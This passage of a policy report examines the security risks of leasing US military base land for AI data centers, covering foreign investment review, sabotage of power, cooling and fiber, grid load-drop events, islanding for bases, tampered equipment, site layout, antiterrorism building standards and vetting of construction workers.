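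Whether the committee can examine a land deal depends on how close the land is to a base on the Treasury's list. The committee's power extends one mile from the boundary of some bases and up to 100 miles from others, and near missile fields it covers whole counties. The buyer may file voluntarily, but if nobody files, the committee can open a case itself, as it did with MineOne. It normally has 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation. It can approve the deal, negotiate conditions that reduce the risk, or refer it to the president, who has 15 days to decide. Only the president can prohibit a deal, and presidents rarely have to, because most buyers whose deals run into trouble withdraw first. The MineOne deal was only the eighth to be formally prohibited in the country's history and the first under the new power over land (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2024, *CFIUS Update*).

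The list has had serious gaps. In 2022 the committee concluded that it had no authority over 370 acres that Fufeng, a Chinese food company, had bought about 12 miles from Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota. After the Air Force called the project a significant threat, the city withdrew its support. The Treasury added Grand Forks to the list in 2023 and about 60 more sites late in 2024. In its *DOD Statement on the President's Decision*, the Department of Defense describes an annual review of the list and asks the public to keep sending tips.

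This process matters less for the leased plots than for the land around them, because the Army or Air Force can decline to lease to a foreign company. A multibillion-dollar data center will attract suppliers, storage yards and worker housing just outside the fence, and a foreign buyer could acquire one of those without the base commander hearing about it. The process could also matter if the lessee later sold a stake to a foreign investor. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) notes that the committee may review foreign investments in American data center businesses, especially those involving advanced computing or large amounts of sensitive data.

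### Who owns the lessee and who rents from it

Carlyle and the investment firms behind CyrusOne raise money from pension funds, insurers and wealthy families around the world, and from foreign governments' investment funds. Mubadala, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, bought 7.5% of Carlyle in 2007. Such investment is normal in the industry and isn't evidence that a foreign state is involved in either project. Investors in a fund usually have no say in how it runs a building. But public accounts of the two deals don't name the investors whose money the firms will use, so outsiders can't check whether a foreign state is among them.

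RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors. An investor with influence could ask for a tour, a technical report or a job for a particular person, and the staff might find it hard to refuse. Guards and firewalls wouldn't catch such a request because it would look like ordinary business.

The government's test for this is called foreign ownership, control or influence. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency applies it to companies that want access to classified information. The agency checks whether a foreign interest has the power, directly or indirectly, to influence the company's decisions in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts, even if nobody has used that power.

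The company first fills in a questionnaire, reporting any foreign owner of 5% or more of its voting shares, any director or senior manager who is not a US citizen, foreign debts and contracts, and substantial foreign income. If the agency sees a problem, the remedy depends on how much power the foreigner has. For a small shareholder who can't appoint a director, the board may only have to pass a resolution excluding the shareholder from classified matters. An owner with real control may have to hand its votes to American citizens with clearances, who then run the company largely without it. The company must continue to report changes after approval.

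This is a good test for the firm that runs an isolated campus for classified work, but it fits the other projects less well. A lessee that handles nothing classified needs no clearance and might never face the test unless the lease required it. A 2019 law extends similar checks to many unclassified defense contracts worth more than $5 million, but it exempts commercial products and services, and a lease of land is not a purchase. The test also covers only the company that holds the clearance, not its customers.

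The customers may be the harder problem. In 2024 The Information reported that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting advanced Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States, although American rules forbade selling it the same chips in China. Morgan Lewis reports that a bill in Congress would let regulators control such remote access, and that the Commerce Department has not issued the data center supply chain rules it once planned. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips on an American base, perhaps through a reseller, unless the lease or the lessee's policy prevented it.

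How much such a customer could learn about the base depends on what it rents. A customer that uses chips over the internet sees almost nothing of the site and is a danger mainly to other customers, if their computers are poorly separated from the ones it uses. A company that rents space for its own racks can bring in equipment and has a legitimate reason to send technicians regularly to maintain it. The Army's preference for carrier-neutral buildings raises the same issue with telecommunications companies. In 2021 the Federal Communications Commission revoked China Telecom's license to offer telephone service in the United States on national security grounds, but the company still had network equipment in American commercial data centers years later. A lessee that wanted to protect the base would focus most on customers who need physical access to the building.

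## Sabotage and shared power, water and cooling

A technician who can reach a data center's equipment can damage it as well as spy on it. Much of the equipment that keeps the computers running is outside the computing halls, and some is off the base, so a saboteur can stop the computers without touching them. If the base depends on the same substation, pipes or cables, some of its work may stop too. But a data center with its own power plant could also supply the base when the public grid fails.

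### The parts that are hard to replace

Large transformers are probably the worst thing to lose. Manufacturers build them to order, and the biggest weigh hundreds of tons. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in mid-2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large power transformer and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power station to the grid. It also estimated that power transformer prices had risen 77% since 2019. Older Energy Department figures of up to $7.5 million for a large unit suggest that the biggest now cost more than $10 million, before transport and installation. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, using data from 2023 and 2024, says China makes more than 70% of the world's transformer steel, so a trade dispute could lengthen the wait.

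The wait for replacement transformers matters much more than their price. A 1-gigawatt complex that lost its transformers could leave tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips idle for two years while newer chips overtook them. Keeping a spare transformer on site would be a cheap precaution.

A data center with its own power station depends less on the grid but has to protect the station's turbines. In 2025 manufacturers quoted some buyers waits of up to seven years for large gas turbines. New combined-cycle plants cost roughly $2 billion to $2.5 billion per gigawatt.

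Cooling failures leave less time to react than power failures, because batteries and generators cover a power cut but densely packed AI servers can overheat within minutes. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago run by CyrusOne, the company the Army has chosen for Dugway, stopped trading on CME, the world's largest futures exchange, for about ten hours. Bloomberg later reported that staff and contractors had not followed the cold-weather procedure. The failure was an accident, but it shows how much damage someone with legitimate access can do.

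Backup equipment brings its own risks. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon shut down more than 600 computer systems. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no other copy. Diesel generators are more familiar and easier to repair, but many data centers store only a day or two of fuel, so they need deliveries to keep running through a longer outage.

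If someone cuts the fiber-optic cables, the computers keep running but customers cannot reach them. Crews can usually splice a cable within hours or days, so losing one is much less damaging than losing a transformer. Facility control systems may be a more serious weakness because one set of computers can affect a whole building. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says that people tend to overlook these systems and that an attacker who controlled cooling or fire suppression could shut down all the servers.

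American Security Project explains that a fully fault-tolerant design duplicates the power, the cooling and even the AI hardware. A company that trains AI models may reasonably decide that an occasional outage costs less than buying everything twice. The Army might not accept outages in its own share of the computing. It would then have to ask for the duplicate equipment and give up something else in the lease.

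### Insiders, local attackers and state services

#### Insiders

Insiders are allowed near the equipment and know which parts matter. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches were five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders, though these figures cover more than sabotage. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, gave insiders its highest rating among the threats to the power system in its January 2026 roadmap for security standards.

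In the clearest case of cloud sabotage, an engineer who had resigned from Cisco got back into the company's systems on Amazon's cloud in 2018 and deleted 456 virtual machines. More than 16,000 customer accounts for its online meeting service stopped working, some for two weeks, and Cisco spent about $2.4 million on repairs and refunds. A court sentenced him to two years in prison.

Sabotage can shut a power plant for months. In August 2014 someone deliberately damaged the turbine at Doel 4, a Belgian nuclear reactor, and the plant stayed shut until December. The authorities have never publicly identified the culprit, although only a limited number of people had access. The case is a reason to take as much care with the staff of a power plant that supplies a leased data center as with the people who enter the computing halls.

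#### Local attackers

On the evening of 3 December 2022, someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, next to Fort Bragg. About 45,000 homes and businesses lost power, and the utility, Duke Energy, took until 7 December to restore it. The county closed schools and imposed a curfew. The state medical examiner later ruled that the death of an 87-year-old woman whose oxygen machine had stopped was a homicide. After more than two years, investigators had made no arrest and had not established a motive.

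No blackout was reported on Fort Bragg itself, but many soldiers live in the county, so the outage reached their families. Nothing suggests that the attacker was aiming at the Army. The case still matters for the data center the Army wants there, because the substations were outside the base and the base's guards could not have protected them.

A larger attack in California did less harm to customers. In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose. Repairs took 27 days and cost more than $15 million, but the utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power. Moore County had fewer alternative routes. A gigawatt data center could be worse off than either area, because few other substations could supply that much power.

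Some local attackers have targeted data centers. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texas man who planned to blow up an Amazon data center in Virginia and hoped this would disable much of the internet. An undercover agent had given him fake explosives. He received ten years in prison.

Evidence of attacks on American data centers in 2025 and 2026 is thin. American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have used homemade explosives against generators and other outdoor equipment, but it gives no places, dates or damage figures. Operators rarely have to report intrusions, so some may not be publicly known. Bloomberg Government described a shooting at the home of an Indianapolis official who had supported a local data center, and said that the FBI had increased its contact with operators. The shooting suggests that opposition to data centers can turn violent, though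 it targeted a person rather than a data center.

Concern about the physical security of data centers has grown faster than the public record of damage. The share of surveyed professionals who called physical security a leading threat to American data centers rose from 40% in 2024 to 61%, according to the American Security Project. In May 2026, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam of Northern Virginia introduced a bill on the safety of people who live near data centers, some within 100 feet. The bill would also require the Department of Homeland Security to consider power lines and water systems, according to his office's *Rep. Subramanyam Introduces Bill to Protect Homes and Property Near Data Centers* (2026).

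A base's patrols and gates would deter most local attackers, but that protection ends at the last pole or pipe on base property.

#### State services

As far as anyone has shown, foreign governments have done more to prepare sabotage in the United States than to carry it out. The FBI identified about 200 American infrastructure organizations that the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon had broken into, including 13 gas pipeline operators and Houston's port, according to the American Security Project. In February 2024 the US government said the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years so they could disrupt them if war broke out over Taiwan.

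In November 2023 hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over controllers at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff had to run equipment by hand, but customers kept their water. Russia's attack on Ukrainian power companies in December 2015 did more harm, cutting electricity to about 225,000 customers for several hours.

These cases make a state attack on a base's utilities plausible, but probably only in a serious crisis. A foreign service that caused a small outage in peacetime would reveal, and so lose, access that it might need in a war. The base commander should therefore expect the most capable saboteur to act when units are preparing to deploy and when spare parts and repair crews are hardest to find.

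### The day 1,500 megawatts disappeared

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a protective device failed on a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia. Automatic controls disconnected the line and repeatedly reconnected it, and it short-circuited six times in 82 seconds. Each short circuit lasted less than a tenth of a second but cut the voltage nearby to between 25% and 40% of normal. Data centers in the area responded by switching about 1,500 megawatts of demand to their own backup systems.

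According to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, the data centers disconnected this demand themselves, through controls meant to protect their servers. The utility's equipment disconnected none of it. Some of these controls count voltage dips and, typically after three within a minute, switch the building to backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

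Each data center had protected itself, but their combined drop in demand created a problem for the grid. When demand suddenly falls, power stations produce more electricity than is being used, so the grid's frequency and voltage rise. In this case the frequency rose only from 60 to 60.047 hertz, but voltage reached 7% above its nominal level and operators had to bring it down. Although nobody else lost power, NERC was concerned because grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station but not for the loss of this much demand.

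A similar event on 17 February 2025 also took about 1,500 megawatts of demand off the grid in Virginia. The largest so far was on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure on another 230-kilovolt line led data centers in the same area to drop 2,970 megawatts. The voltage rose so sharply that a second group of data centers, with 1,099 megawatts of demand, disconnected too. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and all or part of 12 other states, put the total at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the electricity its customers were using. It rebalanced the system within nine minutes.

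The second group matters most for a military base because those data centers were reacting to the rise in voltage after their neighbors suddenly disconnected. This suggests that the same rise could trip sensitive equipment on a base next door. No one attacked the grid on either day, but a saboteur who damaged a line might set off the same reaction without intending to.

The grid regulator NERC has since reviewed about 33,000 megawatts of operating data center demand and found that grid models could not predict how 77% of it would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. NERC issued its highest-level alert in May 2026. On 16 July the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards by the end of the year, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability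 Standards* (2026).

In October, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) described the draft, which would apply to computing sites of 50 megawatts or more that connect at 100 kilovolts or above. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to the commission in November. But PJM does not expect the most relevant rule, on how large a dip a data center must tolerate without disconnecting, until 2027.

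Texas acted sooner, and its own rules on tolerating dips took effect on 1 August 2026. They should help at Fort Hood but do not cover Fort Bliss, because El Paso is on the western grid rather than the one that serves most of Texas.

In *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (POWER Magazine), Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues that data centers should coordinate their settings with the utility and stop using controls that keep a whole campus disconnected for hours. He acknowledges that some existing buildings cannot do this and that some fixes would take years. Those limits do not apply to a new data center on a base, so the Army could require these settings in the design without waiting for the federal rule.

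### How trouble spreads between the data center and the base

#### A shared substation

A base that uses 110 megawatts might draw it from the same substation as a 1-gigawatt data center. If a cable in the data center short-circuits, breakers should isolate that cable in a fraction of a second, and people on the base would notice only a flicker. If the breakers are set badly, the substation may cut off power to everyone. If the data center switches to its batteries, about nine-tenths of the substation's demand disappears at once, and the base's voltage jumps.

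A fault on the base affects the data center less, because it has batteries. But several dips in quick succession could send the whole complex to its diesel generators for hours, using up fuel it might need later. Hackers could also cause trouble by taking control of a data center's workload. American Security Project warns that they could then make its power demand rise or fall by more than 100 megawatts, roughly the entire demand of a large base.

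The worst fault that the base and the company could share is a fire that destroys the transformers. The base would wait two years or more for replacements, as the company would, although it needs much smaller units that are easier to find. Separate transformers with fire walls between them, supplied by separate lines, would remove most of this danger. Some operators already build their own substations for security reasons, according to Bloomberg Government.

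#### A shared gas line

The most likely power source at Fort Bliss is a gas-fired plant. Such plants normally burn gas as it arrives by pipeline. If the pipeline stops delivering gas, the plant and any gas-fired backup generators on the base will fail together, even though they seem to be independent backups.

This happened in Texas in February 2021. Cold weather froze gas equipment and power plants, causing blackouts that cut electricity to gas wells and compressors, which left the power plants with even less gas. More than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power. A plant at Fort Hood that relied on the same pipelines might not have helped the base that week. Turbines that can also burn stored liquid fuel would help in such a shortage, but they cost more.

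A break in the line on the data center's side could also leave the base's boilers without gas. The base uses far too little gas to affect the plant much, but an accident on the base could do so if it damaged the main pipe.

#### A shared water supply

A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to the American Security Project. If it takes that water from the base's system, a burst main on the data center's plot could lower the pressure in barracks and fire hydrants. If the base's pumping station fails, the data center loses its cooling water and may have to shut down before anyone on the base runs out of drinking water. Hospitals and fire crews should get water first, but a company facing the loss of expensive equipment may disagree, so the base and the company need to settle the order of priority in advance.

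The weak point may be a small utility outside the base. The American Security Project reports that most water systems serving large groups of data centers have few IT staff and old control software. Aliquippa's water system was similarly limited.

The Army's November request sets requirements that would reduce this risk. Projects must use water unfit for drinking in their industrial processes, avoid drawing on aquifers, and return or save at least as much water as they use, according to Holland & Knight. MeriTalk's *Army Reaches Conditional Deal for Hyperscaled Data Centers* reported that the developers at Fort Bliss and Dugway may build their own water supplies. Separate pipes would protect the base from a burst main, but separate wells can still lower the same groundwater.

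#### A shared fiber route

Cables for the data center and the base may run through one trench or enter through one gate because digging is expensive. A careless digger or a saboteur could then cut both. Customers, including any Army units elsewhere, would lose access to the data center even though the building was intact. The base would lose much of its ordinary communication and have to rely on satellites and radio for urgent messages.

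In 2014 and 2015 the FBI investigated at least 11 deliberate cable cuts in the San Francisco Bay Area, and most customers were back online within a day or so. A hyperscale data center usually brings several new cable routes. If the Army got capacity on a route that entered from the other side of the base, the base might have better communications than before.

### Keeping the base running when the grid fails

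Islanding means running a site on its own power while disconnected from the public grid. For a base near a gigawatt power plant, it could be the greatest security benefit of the arrangement.

The Army's current backup power could be much better. Jeff Waksman, a senior Army energy official, told reporters in August that all of the Army's critical infrastructure relies on liquid fuel, mainly diesel, for backup power, and that the Army might not be able to move fuel freely in a war (Military Times' *US Army taps 5 firms to build on-base microreactors* (2026)). Congress requires every base to test whether it can operate for eight hours without outside power (U.S. Army's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start*). The U.S. Army's *Cutting the Cord to Test Energy Resilience*, which describes an unannounced exercise at Fort Bragg, reports that in such tests, critical systems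 at some installations failed to start or stopped within an hour.

#### The November 2026 requirement

Under the request for the nine bases, the developer must supply the base with power within one hour of any grid outage and continue without a break for at least 14 days. The Army prefers proposals that offer up to 90 days. The plant must be able to run disconnected from the grid, switch over automatically and cut power to less important uses, and the developer must test all this before commercial operation and at least once a year afterward. Holland & Knight reports that the Army will not evaluate a proposal that fails to offer the minimum. The developer also pays for any new equipment the base needs to receive the power, according to the National Law Review.

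In June the Army had made a less demanding request for seven eastern bases. It wanted power only when an outage lasted more than four hours, with the same 14-day minimum, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience* (2026).

Under the new one-hour limit, the base's own generators must still cover a gap of up to an hour, and in the tests some of them did not last that long. The limit also affects the choice of plant, because a large combined-cycle plant that has gone cold can take several hours to restart. Such a plant would need to keep running when the grid failed, or have smaller engines that start quickly.

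#### A worked example at Fort Hood

Fort Hood's peak demand was about 110 megawatts in 2014, according to the U.S. Army's *Request for Proposals issued for a Large-Scale Renewable Energy Solar & Wind* (2014). The figure is old, but it gives the right scale. Suppose a developer builds a 1,000-megawatt data center with four gas-fired units of 300 megawatts each. If the grid fails and the base has first claim on the power, the supply would look like this:

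| Units running | Total output | For the base | Left for the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,200 MW | 110 MW | 1,090 MW, enough for full operation |
| 3 | 900 MW | 110 MW | 790 MW, a cut of about a fifth |
| 2 | 600 MW | 110 MW | 490 MW, about half |
| 1 | 300 MW | 110 MW | 190 MW, about a fifth |

Even with three of its four units out of action, the plant could supply the whole base. No other planned source comes close. The 15 gas generators that back up Fort Moore in Georgia produce only 9.7 megawatts together, according to the U.S. Army's *Readiness exercise tests Fort Moore's energy resilience*. The Army also plans a nuclear microreactor for Fort Hood, but officials told Military Times that these reactors are not meant to power an entire base.

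But a plant built for a 100-megawatt data center, the smallest the Air Force would accept, could not quite meet Fort Hood's peak power demand even with the data center switched off.

Fuel is the next constraint. Supplying 110 megawatts for 14 days takes about 37,000 megawatt-hours. At roughly 14 kilowatt-hours a gallon, that would require about 2.6 million gallons of diesel, or some 330 tanker trucks, which a base could store. Running the data center at full power for the same period would take about 24 million gallons. If its gas supply failed, the sensible plan would be to shut down nearly all the commercial computing and save the stored fuel for the base and the Army's own servers. Commercial customers might object, so their contracts would have to allow the shutdown.

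The hardest technical problem is that the data center may suddenly disconnect to protect its servers. When 3,800 megawatts of demand disconnected in July 2026, PJM had hundreds of power stations to absorb the shock. An islanded plant would have almost none of that help. If the data center suddenly dropped its 1,000 megawatts, only about a tenth of the demand would remain. The turbines would speed up, and protective controls might shut them down, which could leave the base without power.

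Engineers can prevent this with large batteries that absorb the surplus, equipment that turns it into heat, and a separate smaller generator for the base. The base would need the smaller generator anyway, since a 300-megawatt turbine runs poorly when the base uses only 50 megawatts at night. The yearly test should include a sudden loss of the data center while the plant is running as an island, because a test with only planned reductions in demand would miss the main danger.

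With those precautions, the arrangement would protect a base well against storms, blackouts and attacks on distant substations like the ones in Moore County. It would help much less if someone damaged the plant itself or the switches that connect it to the base. The base should keep its diesel generators for command posts, hospitals and other critical buildings even after the plant opens.

### Tampered equipment: proof and allegation

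A saboteur who reached the equipment in the factory would not have to pass the base's gates. States have tampered with goods before delivery. In September 2024 pagers that Israel had secretly packed with explosives blew up across Lebanon, killing at least 12 people and wounding nearly 3,000. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and added surveillance tools. Neither case involved power equipment, but both show that buyers may not notice when an intelligence service has altered their order.

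The evidence about Chinese electrical equipment in the United States is weaker. In 2019 federal officials diverted a large Chinese-made transformer from the port of Houston to a national laboratory in New Mexico. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in 2020, and some commentators have since claimed that inspectors found a backdoor. The government has never published any such finding. A transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, so anything hidden in one would most likely be in the electronics that monitor and adjust it.

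Unexpected communication devices have turned up in other equipment. Congressional investigators reported in 2024 that some Chinese-made port cranes contained cellular modems that the ports had not ordered. In 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented radios in some batteries and in some Chinese solar inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and did not identify the manufacturers. A modem may be there for ordinary maintenance, and no one has shown publicly that China has used any of these devices for sabotage.

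There is stronger evidence that manufacturers can disable equipment remotely. In November 2024, inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and several other countries during a commercial dispute, apparently over sales territories and without government involvement. A similar lockout of a data center's batteries or cooling units could be serious, whatever the motive.

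In December 2023, Duke Energy disconnected a working system of large batteries made by the Chinese company CATL at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. It did so as a precaution after members of Congress objected, and then decided to remove the batteries. CATL denied that they were a danger, and nobody has published evidence of a hidden function. Replacing suspect equipment after installation is expensive, which is one reason the Army's November request restricts suppliers from the start and some in Congress want a wider ban on certain foreign components.

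The best-known allegation of server tampering remains unproven. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached Apple and Amazon. All three companies denied it, the Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them, and no one has publicly produced an altered board. Such an attack is possible in principle. In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan showed that someone in a chip factory could add a tiny hidden circuit that ordinary tests would be very unlikely to find.

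Counterfeit equipment is a more ordinary problem, and it is better documented. In 2024 a court sentenced a Florida man to more than six years in prison for selling fake Cisco network equipment, mostly old Chinese devices with new labels. Some of it reached the US military, including systems that supported fighter aircraft. The devices often failed, although the man's motive was profit.

The most damaging proven case involved American software. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a Texas company whose program helps organizations manage their networks. About 18,000 customers downloaded the update, though the hackers exploited far fewer of them. A rule excluding only Chinese parts would not have stopped this attack. It would still be worth having for batteries, inverters and controllers that a manufacturer can connect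 to from abroad, provided the lessee also tests what it buys from American suppliers and can run the site with every manufacturer's remote connection switched off.

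## Keeping people, buildings and vehicles apart

Many ways to spy on a base or sabotage a data center depend on someone who has a reason to be there. Limiting where that person can go is cheapest before the fence, roads and walls are built. The choice of where to put the leased land in relation to the base's fence affects all the others.

### Which side of the fence

| Layout | Who guards it | Who may enter | What a breach would expose |
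|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the base fence | Military police at the base gates, the lessee's guards at the building | People who pass the base's entry checks | The data center and the base, because an intruder posing as a worker is already past the main gate |
| On base land outside the fence | The lessee's guards and local police | Anyone the lessee admits | Mainly the data center, since the base still has its own fence |
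| In a fenced enclave beside the base, with its own gate | The lessee's guards at the gate, military patrols along the shared fence | Anyone the lessee admits, with a second check for anyone crossing into the base | The data center, close views of the base, and any crossing point in the shared fence |

In February 2026 Fort Bragg's director of public works said that developers were looking at six parcels outside the gates, near Spring Lake and Spout Springs, according to Cardinal & Pine. Workers there would never need to enter the base. But the Spring Lake land is next to Simmons Army Airfield, so workers at that site would still be close to Army helicopter operations.

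Edwards is offering land inside its perimeter. The U.S. Air Force's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* advertises "the security and tax benefits of military-patrolled federal property." But the same page still proposes moving the fence, which would leave the data centers and the patrols on opposite sides of it. A railroad splits one of the parcels, which would complicate any new fence.

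The situation is less clear at the two Texas bases. The Fort Bliss plot runs along the fence line, so the Army could still choose to keep it inside the fence or turn it into an enclave. For Fort Hood, Nieberg reports the distance to homes and businesses, but not to the units on base.

Before the building opens, the lessee, the county and the base also need to agree on who will respond to alarms. Strategic Partnerships, a consulting firm, reports that the Army's early 2026 request makes the developer responsible for fencing, access roads, and police and fire protection. A company can hire guards, but they usually have far less power to arrest people than police officers do. On some federal land, the county sheriff has little or no authority either.

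An enclave with its own gate and no crossing into the base looks like the best layout for a mostly commercial data center. It keeps thousands of strangers off the base, and military patrols still protect one side. The case for building inside the base fence is stronger when the data center is small and only the military uses it.

### Distance, views and roads

Distance is the simplest protection. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-01* (2003), an earlier edition of its antiterrorism standard for buildings, calls keeping explosives as far away as possible the most cost-effective way to limit their effects. Placing the data center far from a headquarters or flight line also makes spying harder and reduces the danger to the base from the center's own fuel tanks, batteries and gas turbines.

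The Army has told El Paso residents that the data center could be set back from their homes within the plot. If the 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss formed a square, a small building in the middle would be nearly three-quarters of a mile from the edge. Escobar doubts that a setback will help, because the complex and its power plant would almost certainly fill most of the land. Her doubt is reasonable for a 3-gigawatt project. She also reported that in May, two months after choosing Carlyle, the Army had not finished its antiterrorism and force protection assessments. Those assessments could still change the design, but by then they were much less likely to change the plot.

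The military's explosives safety rules also keep occupied buildings away from stored munitions. The Army's November request includes two munitions depots, Blue Grass and Tooele. For large amounts of high explosive, the usual minimum distance is at least 1,250 feet, which could rule out building on parts of a parcel that look empty on a map.

Data centers often have cooling equipment on the roof, and anyone who services it can look over the fence and may have a good view of even a distant military unit. A planner could put solid screens around that equipment, turn the windowless walls toward the base, and keep the offices and parking on the public side. Construction cranes are harder to deal with because they stand taller than the finished building. They are also a hazard to aircraft next to an airfield like Simmons, so the base has two reasons to control where and when they operate.

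Roads matter most during construction. At OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, which is planned to use about 1.2 gigawatts, roughly 6,000 people worked each day in 2025. If the same number came to a base in 4,000 vehicles over two hours, and each gate lane could clear 300 vehicles an hour, the base would need seven lanes for the data center alone. Soldiers would wait in the same traffic, and the guards would be under pressure to hurry. A separate road from the public highway to the plot avoids this and gives workers no excuse to drive past military buildings.

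### Building standards and who must follow them

The Pentagon's rules for designing its own buildings, the Unified Facilities Criteria, cover fences, gates, vehicle barriers and alarm systems. They are mandatory unless the department grants a waiver, according to the Whole Building Design Guide's *About the UFC Program*. For private data centers, by contrast, the U.S. Army's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), the notice for the first four bases, requires the lessee to follow all applicable federal, state and local laws, including building codes. Ordinary building codes protect people from fire and structural failure but do not require designers to plan for an attack.

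The main standard for attacks is the Department of Defense's *DoD Minimum Antiterrorism Standards for Buildings* (2018), which the department last changed in May 2024. It contains 21 standards for permanent buildings. Several would affect the design of a data center:

- **Distance and clear space.** The building must stand a minimum distance from the base perimeter, and the ground around it must offer nowhere to hide a device. There are specific rules for fuel tanks and for electrical and mechanical equipment. These would be awkward for a data center, which normally has rows of generators along its walls.
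- **Vehicles.** The standard restricts access roads, places where drivers can pull up to the door, and parking under the building or on its roof.
- **Structure.** The building must resist progressive collapse, in which the failure of one column brings down much of the rest. Sections built to different standards must be structurally separate.
- **Openings.** Windows need glass that holds together when it breaks. There are also rules for outside doors, roof access, mail rooms and loading docks.
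- **Air and warnings.** Air intakes must be well above the ground, people inside must be able to shut off the ventilation quickly, and a warning system must reach everyone.

Earlier editions of the standard assumed a bomb of a certain size and set distances to match, such as 148 feet between the perimeter and a barracks. The 2018 revision removed those threats and distances, according to NAVFAC (2024), the Navy's engineering command. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Revisions to Antiterrorism Criteria for Buildings* (2019) forecast significant savings as a result. NAVFAC describes the present measures as minimums unconnected to any identified threat, so meeting the standard does not show that a building could withstand a particular attack. The base has to assess its own threats and may need to require more protection than the standard does.

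#### The exception for leased land

The 2003 edition, as amended in 2007, applied to buildings that tenants put up on bases, whoever paid for them. The Department of Defense reasoned that it might later take over such buildings. In 2012 the department added an exemption for enhanced use leases, and the current edition still lists them as an exception. A service that wants the standard to cover a commercial hall should therefore write it into the lease.

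The old reason is weaker for the current projects, because the Army expects the lessee to remove the data center and restore the land when the lease ends. But a lessee could go bankrupt halfway through a 50-year lease, which might leave the Army with buildings it would have designed differently.

The Army would have a better reason to apply the standard to a data center if it occupied part of the building. The Department of Defense argued in the same early edition that its staff deserve equal protection in leased buildings, and the current edition still has rules for those buildings. But the data center could be exempt under another exception, for "low occupancy" buildings. The department has long defined these as buildings where fewer than 11 of its personnel routinely work, or where there is less than one person for every 430 square feet. A 200,000-square-foot hall, the size mentioned in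 the Edwards notice, would need about 465 people to avoid the exception under the second test, and few computing halls have nearly that many. The exception makes sense for a rule meant to save lives, but it doesn't account for the value of the computers.

The Army can fill these gaps by contract. For example, the department's guidance on resisting forced entry and gunfire becomes mandatory when a contract requires it. After the shootings at the Moore County and Metcalf substations, it seems sensible to require a wall that stops rifle bullets around large transformers. The wall would cost little compared with the transformers, especially if the designer left space for it. *Amendment to H.R. 8800* (Garamendi, 2026), offered to the House's annual defense bill, would have required a plan for including physical security as early in design as practicable.

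### Deliveries, workers and their phones

#### Trucks

The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that building a data center takes 50,000 tons of concrete and steel per 100 megawatts. At that rate, a 3-gigawatt complex would need 75,000 truckloads of 20 tons each. Over three years of 300 working days, that is more than 80 heavy trucks a day, not counting deliveries of equipment such as generators and servers.

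Guards cannot take all of these loads apart. For a load of gravel, they could check the driver and look over the load quickly, which would leave more time to inspect equipment that will stay in the building. An inspection yard away from both the halls and the base would let them do this without blocking the road. For the Army's part of the data center, the supplier could seal each shipment at a known warehouse, and guards could check the seal number against a list when the shipment arrived. This would make it harder to tamper with shipments on the road, though it would not detect tampering at the factory.

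#### Background checks and escorts

To enter a base without an escort, a visitor normally has to prove their identity, have an acceptable reason for coming and pass a check of criminal and terrorism records. These checks can find someone with an outstanding warrant, but are much less likely to find a welder with a clean record who is being paid by a foreign intelligence service. If the military service moves the base's fence so that the data center is outside it, even these checks would not apply automatically to the data center's workers, so the lease would have to require them.

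A security clearance goes much deeper, covering a person's foreign contacts, debts and past conduct. It also takes far longer, with top-secret cases averaging about eight months in early 2025. Most of the crew building a commercial data hall would not qualify for a clearance anyway.

Escorts can replace some of this vetting, but they are expensive in large numbers. With one escort for every five workers, a site with 6,000 workers would need 1,200 escorts. If only the 300 workers building the Army's hall needed escorts, 60 would be enough. This is a good reason to make the Army's hall a separate building with its own fence and construction crew. The escorts would also need some knowledge of the work they oversee, which Microsoft's digital escorts often lacked.

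#### Phones, cameras and drones

Banning phones across the whole construction site would be hard to enforce, since builders use them for drawings, time sheets and safety calls. A ban makes more sense inside the Army's hall once the walls are up, with lockers at the door for the phones. Elsewhere the lessee could forbid taking photographs toward the base, though this rule would mainly stop careless people.

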